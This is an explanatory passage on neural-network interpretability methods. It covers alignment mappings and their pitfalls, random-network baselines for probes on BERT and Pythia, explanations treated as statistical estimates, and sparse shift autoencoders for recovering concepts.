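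Testing the mapping on names not used to fit it exposed the problem, because accuracy was low. But new data don't always help. On the puzzle about matching pairs of objects, non-linear mappings scored over 80% on new examples for networks with random weights. They also failed to match one algorithm that the theorem covers, apparently because the mappings were too small. The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" means that a suitable mapping exists, but a search may not find it.

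Geiger and colleagues already define implementing an algorithm relative to a class of mappings, so for them the question is which class to allow. One argument for linear mappings is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do store information that way. They also draw on a philosophical account of representation, in which a state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A mapping that computes the answer itself would seem to fail the requirement about use.

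Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. For other cases, they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be.

Even linear mappings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects but also has a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron. In an example with invented numbers, the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a plural neuron is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The model writes "are" if the plural neuron is above 0.

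Take "The man next to the counter" as the base and "The woman next to the counter" as the source. Their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If we swap along the diagonal between the two neurons, the formula for distributed alignment search gives

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5),

and the model writes "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the verb, when in fact the swap has connected two unrelated neurons. Swapping the gender neuron alone has no effect, which reveals the mistake here. In a real network, someone would have to suspect the mistake and find the two directions first.

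Sutter, Yao and colleagues found features of this kind in pretrained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their mappings were linear but slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Researchers had earlier debated a similar illusion, in which a swap activates a normally dormant pathway. Defenders of distributed alignment search replied that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network.

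### Checking explanations against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. As a similar check for AI, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running an interpretability method on a network with random weights, which can't have learned the task, to see whether the method still produces an explanation.

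The paper's own experiment trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, and then did the same with 100 randomly reset copies. The test statistic is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

If the trained network beats all 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

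Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m. In this test, the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer processes them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and only the model's final layers clearly beat the random copies.

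Random networks do well because much of the answer is already in the input. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and random layers scramble that word without erasing it. Much of the sentiment probe's 92% accuracy could also come from the input. BERT's layers may still add information about sentiment, since the later ones showed a growing advantage that the test may have been too weak to confirm.

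*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to treat every explanation of a network as a surrogate that answers chosen causal questions. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the difference between two answers. Researchers choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and D. For a probe, the questions are about what the network's states predict. For an interchange test, they are about what happens after a swap, and interchange intervention accuracy is simply 1 − L. LIME fits the scheme too, with questions about the outputs on variants of one input.

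The paper treats a circuit or a set of feature weights as a statistical estimate. It recommends that researchers report the estimate's error and uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives, not just a random network. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their software returned. They can shorten the list by considering fewer kinds of explanation or by asking more questions. Restricting the candidates is an assumption, though, and while the scheme requires researchers to disclose their choice of candidates and questions, it doesn't stop them from choosing ones that favour a preferred answer.

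The random-network check would catch the non-linear mappings that scored 100% on untrained models, but it can't show that only one explanation fits. In the network with units A and B, the explanation "only A matters" would be wrong, yet it would probably fit better than it would in most random networks.

### Recovering concepts from how they vary

Joshi and colleagues propose borrowing from causal representation learning, a field that studies when data are enough to recover hidden causal variables. It usually assumes that some variables c, such as sentiment and topic, produce the observations x through an unknown function g:

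x = g(c).

The aim is to recover the variables c from the observations x, apart from the order and scale of the variables. This is impossible without further assumptions, because a mixture of the variables can reproduce the observations just as well. Sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a network's states using a few active features, have the same problem. Many sets of features can achieve a similar score, so a good score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right set.

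Comparing texts that differ in only one concept can show how a network represents that concept. Suppose that a network's state consists of two numbers, sentiment + topic and sentiment − topic. Two texts that differ only in sentiment will differ by the same amount in both numbers, while two that differ only in topic will differ by opposite amounts. Enough pairs of both kinds make it possible to work out which direction belongs to which concept. But if every film review is positive and every restaurant review is negative, sentiment and topic always change together, and no analysis of those reviews can separate them.

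Joshi and colleagues introduced sparse shift autoencoders in 2025. These learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs vary enough in which concepts change, the autoencoders provably recover those concepts, up to order and scale. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the network represents changes in the concepts, and researchers have to check these assumptions for the network and texts they are studying.

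The guarantee also covers only what the network's states contain. Even if the method recovers sentiment uniquely, the network may not use it, so researchers still have to change the sentiment in those states and see whether the output changes.
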